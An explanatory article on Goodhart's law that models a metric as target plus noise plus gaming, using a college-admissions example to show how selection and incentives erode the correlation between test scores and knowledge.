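# A simple model of proxy divergence: when gaming outgrows signal under optimisation pressure

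## What is a proxy, and what are the parts of the model?

A proxy is a quantity that someone measures and acts on because the thing they care about is harder to observe. Schools use exam results as a proxy for learning, and search engines use the text and links of a web page as a proxy for its usefulness. Proxy divergence is the gap that opens between a proxy and the thing it stands for when people or machines work to raise the proxy. It is best known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

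Suppose a college wants to admit the applicants who know the most. It can't observe knowledge directly, so it sets a test and ranks applicants by their scores. Knowledge is the target (G) and the score is the metric (M), also called the proxy. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that anyone who steers a complex system ends up relying on proxies. Many goals can't be observed directly, and no one can foresee every future response to a measure. Choosing consistently among thousands of applicants also requires a single ordering, which in practice means a single number.

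John and colleagues call the resulting problem "proxy failure", by analogy with "market failure". The term covers any divergence of the proxy from the goal, even a partial one, so a test that shows proxy failure can still be worth giving.

### Goodhart's sentence and Strathern's

Around 1970 Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, estimated how much money the British public would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as an argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending in 1971. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, a definition that includes interest-bearing deposits. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributes much of this to the banks. Now free to compete, they offered such high rates on large deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing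 it again. Critics blamed loose monetary policy instead. Broad money did surge before inflation, which strengthened many British monetarists' belief that broad money was the quantity to watch.

Such relationships broke down in most developed economies between 1972 and 1974, and Goodhart was intrigued that the one that broke down worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred indicator. He turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Australia. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) repeat the wording in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*: any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

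The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities. McIntyre (2000) points out that she was following an essay by Keith Hoskin.

These are different claims. Goodhart says that a relationship between quantities, estimated from past data, will tend to fail once an authority uses it for control. Strathern says, without the qualifier "tend to", that any measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a goal. In some cases, including one below, Goodhart's sentence is true and Strathern's is false.

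According to *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), the psychologist Donald Campbell made a related point, arguably before Goodhart. Under Campbell's law, an indicator used for decisions will also distort the social process it is meant to monitor, so the damage may go beyond the measurement.

### The equation

The model splits the metric into three parts:

M = G + noise + H

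H stands for gaming. Suppose an applicant, Ben, has knowledge worth 50 points, meaning that he would average 50 if he could sit many versions of the test with no special preparation. On test day, lucky guesses gain him 5 points. He has also memorised essay templates and learned to spot implausible answers, which adds 20 points without improving his knowledge of any subject. His score is 50 + 5 + 20 = 75.

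Noise is error that nobody chooses. Unless stated otherwise, it is independent of the target, so well-informed applicants are neither luckier nor unluckier than the rest. Gaming is the part of the metric that agents (here the applicants) add on purpose without adding to the target. What counts as gaming depends on what the college wants. If Ben had spent the winter on algebra, and the college cares about algebra, the gain would belong in G. A real preparation course probably adds to both G and gaming, so its effect would have to be split between them.

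"On purpose" has to be read loosely in some cases. John and colleagues apply the idea to peacocks' tails and to habits competing inside a brain, where nobody intends anything. In such cases, gaming is the part of the metric that the pressure has produced without any gain in the target.

The college sees only Ben's score of 75, so it can't tell whether he knows 75 points' worth or 50. Every difficulty in the model comes from this uncertainty.

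No single canonical paper contains this model. It is a family of close relatives from economics, statistics and machine learning, and they differ mainly in what they put between the metric and the target:

- In the simplest case that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, the gap is pure noise.
- Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, make it pure gaming, with some agents better at gaming than others. They build on a framework that Prendergast and Topel published in 1996.
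- Hennessy and Goodhart also write the observed value as the true value plus manipulation, but let everyone manipulate on the same terms.
- In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) there is one all-purpose "discrepancy" between metric and goal, and it need not be independent of the goal.

A result from one member of the family may not hold for the others. Results depend heavily on whether the gap comes from luck or effort, and on whether it is the same for everyone.

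### Variance, correlation and R squared

Ben's extra 25 points do harm only because the college has to compare him with other people, so the table adds three other applicants. Its last three columns show the scores when nobody games, when everybody games by 20 points, and when only Ben does.

| Applicant | Knowledge (G) | Noise | Score, nobody games | Score, all game by 20 | Score, only Ben games by 20 |
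|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 50 | −5 | 45 | 65 | 45 |
| Ben | 50 | +5 | 55 | 75 | 75 |
| Cleo | 70 | −5 | 65 | 85 | 65 |
| Dan | 70 | +5 | 75 | 95 | 75 |
| Average | 60 | 0 | 60 | 80 | 65 |
| R | | | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| R squared | | | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

Variance measures how spread out numbers are. It is the average of their squared distances from the mean. All four applicants are 10 points from the mean knowledge of 60, so the variance of knowledge is 100. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 10 test points. When nobody games the test, the scores are 15, 5, 5 and 15 points from their mean, so their variance is 125. Knowledge contributes 100 of this and noise contributes 25. The two variances add because the noise is unrelated to knowledge.

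Correlation (R) measures how closely two quantities move together. For each applicant, multiply the distance from average on knowledge by the distance from average on the score, keeping the signs. The average of these products is the covariance. Dividing it by both standard deviations removes the units:

R = covariance of G and M ÷ (standard deviation of G × standard deviation of M)

With no gaming, the products are 150, 50, 50 and 150, so the covariance is 100, and R is 100 ÷ (10 × 11.2), or about 0.89. R always lies between −1 and 1. When R is 1, the points fall exactly on a rising straight line. When it is 0, there is no straight-line relation, and when it is below 0, a higher score goes with less knowledge.

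R squared, the share of the target's variance that the metric explains linearly, is easier to interpret. Before the test, the college's best guess for every applicant is 60, and the average squared error of that guess is 100, the variance of knowledge. After the test, the college can draw the best straight line from scores to knowledge, which gives guesses of 48, 56, 64 and 72 and reduces the average squared error to 20. That is an 80 per cent reduction, so R squared is 0.80. When Ben is the only one of the four applicants who games the test, R squared falls to 0.17.

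R has a blind spot, which matters later. Adding the same number of points to every score leaves it exactly where it was.

### Selection and incentives

Optimisation pressure (λ) is how strongly the situation rewards or selects for a higher metric. It comes in two forms.

Under selection, the college picks high scorers from a population that doesn't change. Suppose nobody has prepared. With a bar at 60 points, the college admits Cleo and Dan. With a bar at 70, it admits only Dan, who got 5 of his points by luck. Raising the bar changes nobody's knowledge or score, but it leaves a smaller group in which good luck is more common. How far noise alone can mislead the college is a separate problem. Manheim and Garrabrant use a threshold of this kind, and in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* optimisation means letting the threshold rise without limit.

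Incentives change what agents do. Once applicants know that the score decides who gets in, Ben spends his winter on templates and raises his score from 55 to 75. Frankel and Kartik give similar examples of borrowers who open or close accounts to improve their credit scores and websites that rework their pages for search engines. In their model, agents game more when the decision puts more weight on the data.

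If a college only selects, and has full records of past applicants' scores and eventual knowledge, it can predict the effect of a higher bar. Once applicants have an incentive to game the score, those records are no longer enough, because they describe applicants who had no such incentive. The college would also need to know how people will respond, and who will respond most.

Most real metrics combine selection and incentives. A published admissions rule, for example, both selects applicants and gives them an incentive to game it. Repeated selection can also look like a response to incentives. If tutors copy whichever methods last year's successful applicants used, test tricks will spread even if nobody set out to find them. John and colleagues argue that a passive population exploring by chance will eventually find the easiest ways of producing the proxy, whatever their effect on the goal.

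### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who say that a metric has "stopped working" may mean any of three things, and the answers do not come as a package.

One is whether the metric has risen more than the target. When all four applicants game by 20 points, the average score rises from 60 to 80 while average knowledge stays at 60, but the order of the applicants and R don't change. Hennessy and Goodhart derive a general version of this. If everyone faces the same cost for each point of manipulation, everyone manipulates by the same amount, and the statistician can correct the predictions by lowering one constant in the formula. Goodhart's sentence is true in this case, because the old regularity has collapsed: a score of 75 used to predict knowledge of 72 and now belongs to Ben, whose knowledge is 50. The other famous sentence is false here, because the test is as good a measure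 as before. The gaming is still wasteful, since the agents in Hennessy and Goodhart's model keep manipulating even though they gain nothing from it.

Gaming can also stop the metric from ranking agents correctly. When only Ben games, the average score rises by 5 points, a quarter of the inflation in the previous case, but the damage is far worse because he draws level with Dan and passes Cleo. If the college has two places, it now admits a pair whose average knowledge is 60 instead of 70. The size of the inflation is therefore a poor guide to the loss of information, which depends on how unevenly people game.

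The target itself may also fall. So far no applicant has ended up knowing less, but Ben had limited hours that winter, and if the templates took time away from mathematics, his knowledge might have dropped from 50 to 44. If all four applicants lost the same 6 points this way, R would stay at 0.89, and a college that watched only the correlation would not notice the loss. Conversely, a test can become worthless for ranking applicants while their knowledge stays the same.

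Recent mathematical work separates these questions. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* treats correlation as "only a first check" before looking at the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), on machine learning, distinguishes two regimes under heavy optimisation. In the weak regime, the correlation shrinks towards zero and further optimisation is useless. In the strong regime, the correlation turns negative and further optimisation makes the expected goal worse. "Worse" here refers to the cases that pass the threshold, as when the college admits less knowledgeable people. Ben's neglect of mathematics is a different kind of loss, because he knows less whether or not the college admits him.

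## What happens when the metric's only error is noise?

Suppose that no applicant games the test. The metric is then

M = G + noise

A high cutoff score still favours applicants who got lucky on the test, and the correlation between score and knowledge is lower among admitted students than among all applicants. Both effects occur without any gaming, so a college has to know how large they are before it can blame gaming for anything.

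### How much of a high score is luck?

The best straight line from scores to knowledge has a slope equal to the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Because noise is unrelated to knowledge, the covariance is simply the variance of G, so the slope is

variance of G ÷ (variance of G + variance of noise) = R²

If G and M both stand for distances from their averages, then

expected G, given a score of M = R² × M

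For the four applicants above, whose R squared was 0.80, this shrinks every lead by a fifth. When knowledge and noise both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), the line gives the exact average knowledge of the people at every score.

On a noisier test, knowledge and noise could each have a variance of 1, in units of, say, 10 test points. R squared is then 0.5 and R is 0.71, so on average half of an applicant's lead over the average score is luck. The table shows the results as the college becomes more selective.

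| Share admitted | Average score | Average knowledge | Average knowledge if the college could select on knowledge | R among the admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top half | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.75 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.67 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 3.37 | 0.25 |
| Top one in a million | 7.00 | 3.50 | 4.95 | 0.19 |

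Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect regressional Goodhart: whoever selects on a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. They regard it as the most fundamental of their four variants of Goodhart's law, and as unavoidable, because an inexact metric will diverge from the goal in the tail. In the table, the gap widens from 0.57 in the top half to 3.50 in the top one in a million, but average knowledge also rises at each step. At every level of selectivity, the college gets 71 per cent (R) of what a perfect test would have given it.

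The same arithmetic applies to picking the best of many candidates. In *Photons = Tokens*, a paper on the economics of AI computation, Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) find that the expected real gain is R squared times the apparent gain, however many candidates there are. They call the rest of the apparent gain "pure gaming", although nobody in their model games the metric.

A college that takes scores at face value will expect its top 1% to be 3.77 units above average and will be disappointed. If it knows R squared, it can halve that figure in advance. But it has no reason to change whom it admits, because halving every applicant's lead over the average doesn't change their ranking.

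### Why does the correlation fall among the admitted?

In the top 1%, R is 0.30 instead of 0.71, although the test is exactly as accurate as before. Selecting by score reduces the variance of scores from 2 to 0.19, so the college is now using the test to distinguish between people with similar scores. Selection removes much less of the variation in knowledge, because people with identical scores still differ in how much they know, with a variance of 0.5 at every score. Among those admitted, the score therefore explains only about 0.05 of the variance in knowledge and leaves 0.5 unexplained.

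Psychologists call this range restriction. In its direct form, people are selected from the top score down, and outcomes exist only for those selected. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* gives the example of Austrian medical schools that choose students solely by an entrance examination. The psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an examination by how well it predicts the order of merit within the group it selected. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) reports that studies of student selection still often don't correct for the effect.

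In their own simulation of 1,000 applicants, an entrance test correlated 0.57 with later success, but only 0.37 among the 20 per cent who were admitted. Part of the drop arose because they selected on the sum of test score and school grades. Applicants admitted with weak test scores tended to have strong grades, which hid some of the test's predictive value. Removing the influence of grades raised the correlation only to 0.40, and they attribute the remaining gap between 0.40 and 0.57 to range restriction.

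A standard formula, due to the psychologist Robert Thorndike, undoes direct range restriction. Let r be the correlation among the admitted, and let u be the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among the admitted. Then

R among all applicants = u × r ÷ √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

(Zimmermann and colleagues print u where u² belongs under the root.) In the worked example u is 1.41 ÷ 0.44, or about 3.2, and the formula turns 0.30 back into 0.71. The formula assumes that the line relating scores to outcomes stays straight below the cut-off, and that outcomes scatter around it equally widely there. The college can't normally check either assumption, because it never sees how rejected applicants would have done. Zimmermann and colleagues cite one study that could check, because its researchers let learner drivers who had failed the theory test take the practical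 test anyway. The researchers then hid those drivers' practical results and tried to recover the true correlation from the rest. A more elaborate method than Thorndike's recovered it well.

For a real college test, the correction requires more trust. In *SAT Score Relationships with College GPA*, Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2024) followed students who entered 70 American colleges in 2018. They estimated the correlation between SAT scores and first-year college grades at about 0.53, after correcting it to represent everyone in that year's graduating class who took the SAT. The corrected figure covers many people whose college grades nobody observed, and it comes from the College Board, which runs the test. Some correction is still needed, because the uncorrected figure would understate how useful the test is for choosing among applicants. A low correlation among admitted students is therefore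 poor evidence of gaming, and distinguishing gaming from the effect of selection requires data from outside that group.

### What if the noise has a heavy tail?

As a normal test becomes more selective, the correlation among the top scorers falls towards zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* and add that it happens "extremely slowly". In the worked example, R would still be about 0.13 among the top one in a trillion. If the noise were a tenth as spread out as knowledge, R would still be about 0.7 among the top one in five thousand billion billion.

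This reassuring result depends on the shape of the noise distribution. The tail of a distribution is its far end, where the rare large values are. In a light tail, large values become rare at least as fast as in an exponential distribution, where each further step multiplies the probability by the same fraction. The normal distribution has an even lighter tail than the exponential. In a heavy tail, large values become rare more slowly than in an exponential distribution. A scanner that reads nearly every answer sheet correctly but occasionally adds hundreds of points would produce heavy-tailed noise.

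Suppose a test has no maximum score, and half the applicants know enough to earn 50 points while the other half know enough to earn 70. To clear a bar of 100, the stronger applicants need 30 points of luck and the weaker ones need 50. The mix of applicants who clear it depends on how much rarer 50 points of luck is than 30. The table gives the average knowledge of those above the bar for three kinds of noise. For the power law, the chance of gaining more than x points from luck is (10/x)³, for any x of at least 10.

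| Noise | Bar at 80 | Bar at 100 | Bar at 200 | Bar at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | 69.8 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Exponential, mean 10 | 67.6 | 67.6 | 67.6 | 67.6 |
| Power law | 69.3 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 60.3 |

With normal noise, the extra 20 points of luck that weaker applicants need become harder to get as the bar rises, so those applicants disappear from the group that passes. With exponential noise, needing 20 more points makes an applicant 7.4 times less likely to pass wherever the bar is, so raising it further doesn't change the mix of people who pass. Under the power law, someone who needs 950 points of luck is almost as likely to get them as someone who needs 930, so knowledge hardly matters and the average falls back towards 60, where it would be with no test.

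El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove the last two patterns for knowledge spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum. Under exponential noise, expected knowledge reaches a plateau and the correlation above the bar is exactly zero. Under power-law noise, expected knowledge rises and then returns to its level without selection, while the correlation turns negative before fading to zero.

The correlation between score and knowledge is negative above the bar because, under a power law, applicants who needed more luck to reach the bar tend to overshoot it by more. With the power law in the table, the average overshoot is half the luck needed. At a bar of 200, applicants who know 70 need 130 points of luck and average a score of 265, while those who know 50 need 150 points and average 275.

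If knowledge has a heavy tail too, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If knowledge has the heavier tail, the correlation among top scorers approaches 1, because extremely high scores almost always come from extremely knowledgeable applicants. If the noise has a much heavier tail, the correlation becomes negative.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a strict rule of thumb from the power-law case: it may be counter-productive to select a smaller share of candidates than √(1/R² − 1). With an R of 0.9, that means admitting nearly half of them, and selecting the top 1% would need an R of 0.99995. The rule can't be general, because with normal noise and an R of only 0.71, the college kept gaining from being more selective all the way to the top one in a million. Even in their own example with two power laws, the rule would put the threshold for harm at about the top one in 256, but harm appeared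 only at around the top one in four million.

### Four outcomes

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, by El-Mhamdi and Adrien Majka, classifies such cases by what happens as the threshold rises without limit.

| Outcome | Correlation above the bar | Expected target above the bar |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Goes to its maximum |
| Benign | Goes to zero | Goes to its maximum |
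| Weak | No condition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | No condition | Goes to its minimum |

(The maximum may be infinite, as for a normal target.) The definitions overlap if read literally. Every strong case also meets the definition of a weak one. With normal knowledge and noise, the correlation is positive at every bar but tends to zero, so the case fits both of the first two rows. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, which suggests that "none" should mean a correlation that does not approach zero.

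They introduce their model as G = M + ξ, where ξ is the discrepancy, but their results use M = G + ξ, the same form as here. Under the first form, a huge positive discrepancy would lower the metric instead of raising it, and the trouble with heavy tails would disappear.

The labels also change meaning between papers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang define "weak" and "strong" by the correlation alone, so limited knowledge with power-law luck counts as strong in their 2024 paper. It counts as weak under the 2025 definitions, because expected knowledge falls back to average but no lower. *Take Goodhart Seriously* uses "benign" when the target has a heavier tail than the error, a case that Majka and El-Mhamdi would count as no Goodhart effect.

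### Can selecting on a noisy score be worse than not selecting?

If the metric's only error is noise that is independent of knowledge, selecting on it can't produce a group that knows less on average than all applicants. An applicant with knowledge g clears a bar at m whenever the noise exceeds m − g. More knowledgeable applicants need less noise to clear the bar, so their chance of clearing it is at least as high as that of less knowledgeable ones. The average knowledge of those above the bar therefore can't fall below the average of all applicants. This argument makes no assumption about tails. Selection may still bring no improvement, and a very high bar can give a worse result than a moderate one.

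How reassuring it is to do as well as a random draw depends on how good the average option is. A college that ends up with typical applicants has wasted money on the test and missed the better students a moderate cutoff would have found. But if most of the available designs for a bridge would collapse, a design chosen no better than at random probably would too.

### What if the error depends on the target?

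Real errors, however, are seldom independent of the target. If a test's maximum score is 100, an applicant who deserves 98 can gain at most 2 points by luck but can lose far more. People also choose a proxy because it works in familiar cases, and its errors may be quite different in unfamiliar ones.

Error that depends on knowledge can cause problems even when the dependence looks harmless. Suppose knowledge is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the test is exact for anyone more than 1 unit from the average. For everyone else, it has normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. A brilliant applicant can score 8 only by having knowledge of 8. A middling applicant with knowledge of 1 needs 7 points of noise, or 3.5 standard deviations, which is very rare but far more likely. The highest scores therefore belong to middling applicants, and expected knowledge settles at 1 as the required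 score rises. If the test had been equally noisy for everyone, expected knowledge would have risen without limit, so making it more accurate for the best applicants made it worse at finding them.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the independence assumption and solve two cases. In the first, target and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and any covariance c between them. For a high bar m,

expected G above the bar ≈ m × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

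The assumption that the target varies more than the error guarantees that a + c, the covariance of metric and target, is positive. Whenever a + c is positive, expected knowledge keeps rising even though the correlation above the bar goes to zero. The outcome is therefore benign whatever the value of c. The sign of a + c can be estimated from ordinary data on the whole population. With jointly normal variables, a metric that starts out positively correlated with the target can't turn harmful through selection alone.

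They add that a negative covariance raises the expected target, which is true for a fixed bar. On a test with a = 100, b = 25 and no covariance, each point of score above a high bar corresponds to about 0.8 points of knowledge. If examiners mark strong applicants harshly and weak ones leniently, so that c = −25, each point corresponds to a full point of knowledge. But fewer applicants clear that bar, and a college with a fixed number of places does slightly worse because R across all applicants drops from 0.89 to 0.87.

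In the second case, the target follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The error has a power-law tail and tends to be larger when the target is lower. A very high score almost always comes from a huge error, and huge errors occur mostly among people who know almost nothing. Expected knowledge above the bar therefore goes to zero, its minimum, which is the strong outcome and far worse than admitting at random. If the error's density falls as the inverse cube of its size, doubling an already high bar cuts expected knowledge to a quarter. A lighter tail makes expected knowledge fall faster, the opposite of its effect when the error is independent of the target.

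El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already built a more extreme example, in which the target has no minimum and its expected value falls without limit. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the target, but its tail is heaviest where the target is lowest. A college that checked only the average and spread of its marking errors, even separately for strong and weak applicants, would find nothing wrong.

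Both examples were constructed to be solvable, and neither paper offers evidence that errors in real admissions tests behave this way. The examples do show that the strong outcome requires the largest errors to fall to the people with the least of the target. There is no reason to expect a scanner fault to favour applicants who know little, but those applicants have a strong reason to look for another way to score.

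## When does gaming erode the correlation between metric and target?

All applicants, whether they know little or a lot, have a reason to look for other ways to score, and the effect on R depends on who finds them. If everyone games equally, R doesn't change. R falls when equally knowledgeable applicants game by different amounts. It approaches zero if those differences are unrelated to knowledge and keep growing faster than the differences in knowledge.

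### Equal gaming

A gain of 20 points for every applicant drops out of the formula for R, because a constant has no variance and no covariance with anything.

The applicants would be better off if they all agreed not to prepare, but any one of them who stopped alone would do worse. Suppose the college knows that preparation adds 20 points and subtracts 20 from every score. Leaving luck aside, Ada, who knows 50 points' worth, has to prepare to be rated at 50, because the college will rate her at 30 if she doesn't.

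Economists call this signal jamming, and their standard model of it is about careers. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, studied workers who have no bonus contract but whose wage in each period depends on how able employers think they are, so a good result today raises tomorrow's wage. The worker knows no more about his own ability than the employers do, so he can't adjust his effort to it, and the employers can work out how hard anyone in his position will try. They subtract that effort from his results and learn as much about his ability as if he had never tried to impress them. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some errors in the mathematics, but the results stayed qualitatively the same. The parallel with test tricks isn't exact, because the worker's extra effort produces something for the employer.

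Equal gaming can still destroy information if the test has a maximum score. Frankel and Kartik analyse a simple model in which agents pile up at the top of the scale. If the maximum were 80 points and all four applicants gamed by 20, Cleo and Dan would tie at 80 and R would fall from 0.89 to 0.82. If they all gamed by 30, Ben would join the tie and R would be 0.58.

### Why do some agents game more than others?

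In Frankel and Kartik's main model, each agent has a "natural action" and a gaming ability, γ. An applicant's natural action is the score she would get if nothing depended on it. The model has no noise, and the natural action is exactly what the college wants to know, so it corresponds to G.

Suppose the college pays a scholarship of β dollars for each point scored. An applicant who adds b points by gaming gains β × b dollars, and it costs him time and money worth

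b² ÷ (2mγ)

Here m is the same for everybody, and it is larger when the test is easier to game. Because the cost rises with the square of b, each extra point is more expensive than the one before. Once he has added b points, the next one costs about b ÷ (mγ). He carries on until that cost equals β, the amount a point is worth to him, which happens when b = mβγ. His score is therefore

M = G + mβ × gaming ability

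Suppose a point is worth $100, and mγ is 0.2 for Ben and 0.05 for Ada. Ben adds 20 points, which earn him $2,000 and cost him $1,000. Ada adds 5 points. If the college doubles the scholarship to $200 a point, Ben adds 40 and Ada adds 10. Gaming then creates a gap of 30 points between them instead of 15, even though they know equally much.

"Ability" is a rather narrow word for γ, since Frankel and Kartik show that the same equation follows if agents face identical costs but differ in how much they want the reward. An applicant may have a high γ because he is good at spotting implausible answers, because his parents pay for a tutor, because he is willing to cheat, or because he needs the money more than others. In the equation, making a test easier to game has the same effect as raising the stakes. Doubling m is equivalent to doubling β, so optimisation pressure (λ) in this model is the product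 mβ.

An earlier version of the idea had someone other than the measured person doing the gaming. Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, model a supervisor who reports on a worker's performance and privately likes or dislikes him. The firm has some information of its own and fines the supervisor for reports that stray from it. The supervisor's bias then equals

liking for the worker × weight of the report in the worker's pay ÷ severity of the fine

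This has the same form as mβγ, with personal liking in place of gaming ability. Prendergast and Topel assume that liking averages zero, so supervisors mark some workers up and others down without inflating the average report. But favouritism makes the reports less informative about talent, so the firm puts more people in the wrong jobs.

They also argue that favouritism differs from ordinary measurement error, which has a given size, because "the compensation scheme itself corrupts the evaluation process". They cite studies, including one on US Navy supervisors, in which supervisors distorted their ratings more when the ratings had larger consequences.

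### How quickly does R fall?

Let r be the correlation across agents between the target and gaming ability, and suppose for now that it is zero. Gaming then enters the formula for R just as independent noise did, adding to the variance of scores but not to their covariance with knowledge.

Frankel and Kartik summarise the balance between the two in one number, the manipulability k. It equals m times the standard deviation of gaming ability, divided by the standard deviation of knowledge. In other words, it is the spread of gaming at a weight of 1, relative to the spread of knowledge. Putting the variances into the definition of R gives

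R = 1 ÷ √(1 + k²β²)

The product kβ is the spread of gaming relative to the spread of knowledge at the weight in use. R is 0.995 when gaming is a tenth as spread out as knowledge, 0.89 when it is half as spread out, 0.71 when the two are equal, and 0.24 when gaming is four times as spread out. A small amount of gaming barely lowers R because its spread is squared in the formula. A college that raised the stakes slightly and found the test as good as ever would therefore have learned very little about the effect of a large increase.

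As kβ rises, the score carries less information about knowledge and more about gaming ability. In this noiseless case, its R squared with knowledge and its R squared with gaming ability add up to 1. At kβ = 0.5 the split is 80 per cent knowledge and 20 per cent gaming ability, and at kβ = 4 it is 6 per cent knowledge and 94 per cent gaming ability. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) establishes the pattern for a broader class of models. As the stakes rise, or as the signal becomes easier to manipulate, agents' behaviour reveals more about their gaming ability and less about their natural actions.

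The 2019 paper adds that showing the same data to more observers can make the data less informative for those who were already using it. Suppose kβ is 0.5 and a second college, equally attractive to applicants, starts paying scholarships on the same test. Each point is now worth twice as much, so kβ rises to 1. The first college's R drops from 0.89 to 0.71, even though the college hasn't changed anything. The same would happen to lenders if landlords and employers began to look at credit scores.

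Unequal gaming alone does not cause a loss, however. Ben's advantage over Ada is a problem because they know the same amount. If gaming ability rose exactly in line with knowledge, gaming would spread out the scores but keep everyone in the right order. The economist Michael Spence's 1973 signalling model has this property because abler people find it easier to send a higher signal. Frankel and Kartik point out that an observer in such a model can work out everyone's ability exactly, however much effort went into the signals. A loss occurs when agents differ in two ways that don't vary together and the college sees only one number.

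### What if pressure widens real differences too?

So far the pressure has left knowledge alone. But a scholarship is also a reason to learn algebra, and if quick learners pull ahead, the real differences between applicants grow. To allow for this, measure knowledge before the pressure and gaming ability in standard deviations, so that each has a variance of 1, and write

M = s × initial knowledge + noise + h × gaming ability

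The signal spread (s) says how far applicants differ in the target at a given pressure, and the gaming spread (h) says how far they differ in gaming. With r still at zero,

R² = s² ÷ (s² + variance of noise + h²)

Frankel and Kartik's formula is the special case in which s is 1, there is no noise and h is kβ. Dividing the top and bottom by s² makes the long-run behaviour easier to see:

R² = 1 ÷ (1 + variance of noise ÷ s² + (h ÷ s)²)

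If the ratio h ÷ s grows without limit, R goes to zero. This can happen even when applicants are learning a great deal, because s can also grow without limit, but more slowly than h. If h and s both grow without limit but h ÷ s stays fixed at c, the noise becomes negligible and R levels off at 1 ÷ √(1 + c²). If s grows without limit and h ÷ s shrinks towards zero, R rises towards 1, so more pressure makes the test better. A test on which everyone games heavily can therefore remain a good one if it also leads the best applicants to learn far more than the rest.

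The table shows two examples, both with a noise variance of 0.25 and a signal spread of 1 + 0.5λ. Gaming accelerates in one (h = 0.25λ²) and grows steadily in the other (h = 0.5λ).

| Pressure (λ) | Signal spread (s) | Accelerating gaming (h) | R | Steady gaming (h) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
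| 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 5 | 16 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.78 |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 0 | No limit | 0.71 |

These growth rates are only illustrations. Whether gaming really tends to outgrow improvement is a separate question, and the algebra can't answer it.

In both versions R rises before it falls. At λ = 0 nobody games, and noise is the test's only source of error. A little pressure spreads applicants' real knowledge further apart while the noise stays the same size, so the noise obscures less. Gaming also begins, but it has little effect at first because h² is tiny while h is small. The same early rise occurs in any test with some noise where gaming starts from zero and grows at a finite rate, provided the pressure widens real differences from the outset.

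With accelerating gaming, R peaks at a pressure of about λ = 0.93 and doesn't fall below its starting value until about λ = 1.8. A college that tried raising the stakes to λ = 1 would correctly find that its test had improved. It would be wrong only if it assumed that eight times that pressure would improve the test further.

A less noisy test is sure to be better only if applicants don't react to the noise, though the formula also seems to imply that this is always so. If a scholarship pays $100 a point, applicants have no reason to react, because an extra point is worth $100 on average however erratic the marking, but a pass mark gives them one. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) models an institution that accepts or rejects applicants after seeing a noisy signal of their effort, where better applicants find effort easier. Extra precision helps the institution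 if the signal is fairly imprecise, but makes it worse off if the signal is already very precise.

At that point there is hardly any error left to remove, because applicants who make no effort almost always fail and those who make enough almost always pass. But the extra precision also makes effort more likely to succeed, so a few more unqualified applicants make the effort, and nearly all of them get in. In Si and Zhou's model, the problem disappears if the institution can commit to a pass mark in advance, because it can set one so high that the extra precision encourages only qualified applicants to make the effort.

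### What if gaming ability goes with knowledge, or against it?

Who games the metric can matter as much as how much gaming there is. Among the four applicants, R fell from 0.89 to 0.41 when only Ben gained 20 points. It would have fallen to 0.71 if only Ada had gained them, and to 0.80 if only Dan had. If only Cleo had, R would have risen to 0.95, because the extra points would have moved her further from the two who know less and made up for her bad luck on the day.

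For the general case, the correlation r between initial knowledge and gaming ability goes back into the formula:

R = (s + r × h) ÷ √(s² + variance of noise + h² + 2 × r × s × h)

When h is much larger than both s and the noise, the numerator is close to r × h and the denominator is close to h, so R tends to r. The score is then an almost perfect measure of gaming ability, and it predicts knowledge only as well as gaming ability does. If gaming ability depends mostly on what parents can spend on tutors, a college that ranks applicants by score is mostly ranking them by that spending.

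The next table keeps the signal spread at 1, leaves out noise and sets h equal to λ.

| Pressure (λ) | R when r = 0.5 | R when r = 0 | R when r = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.24 | −0.28 |
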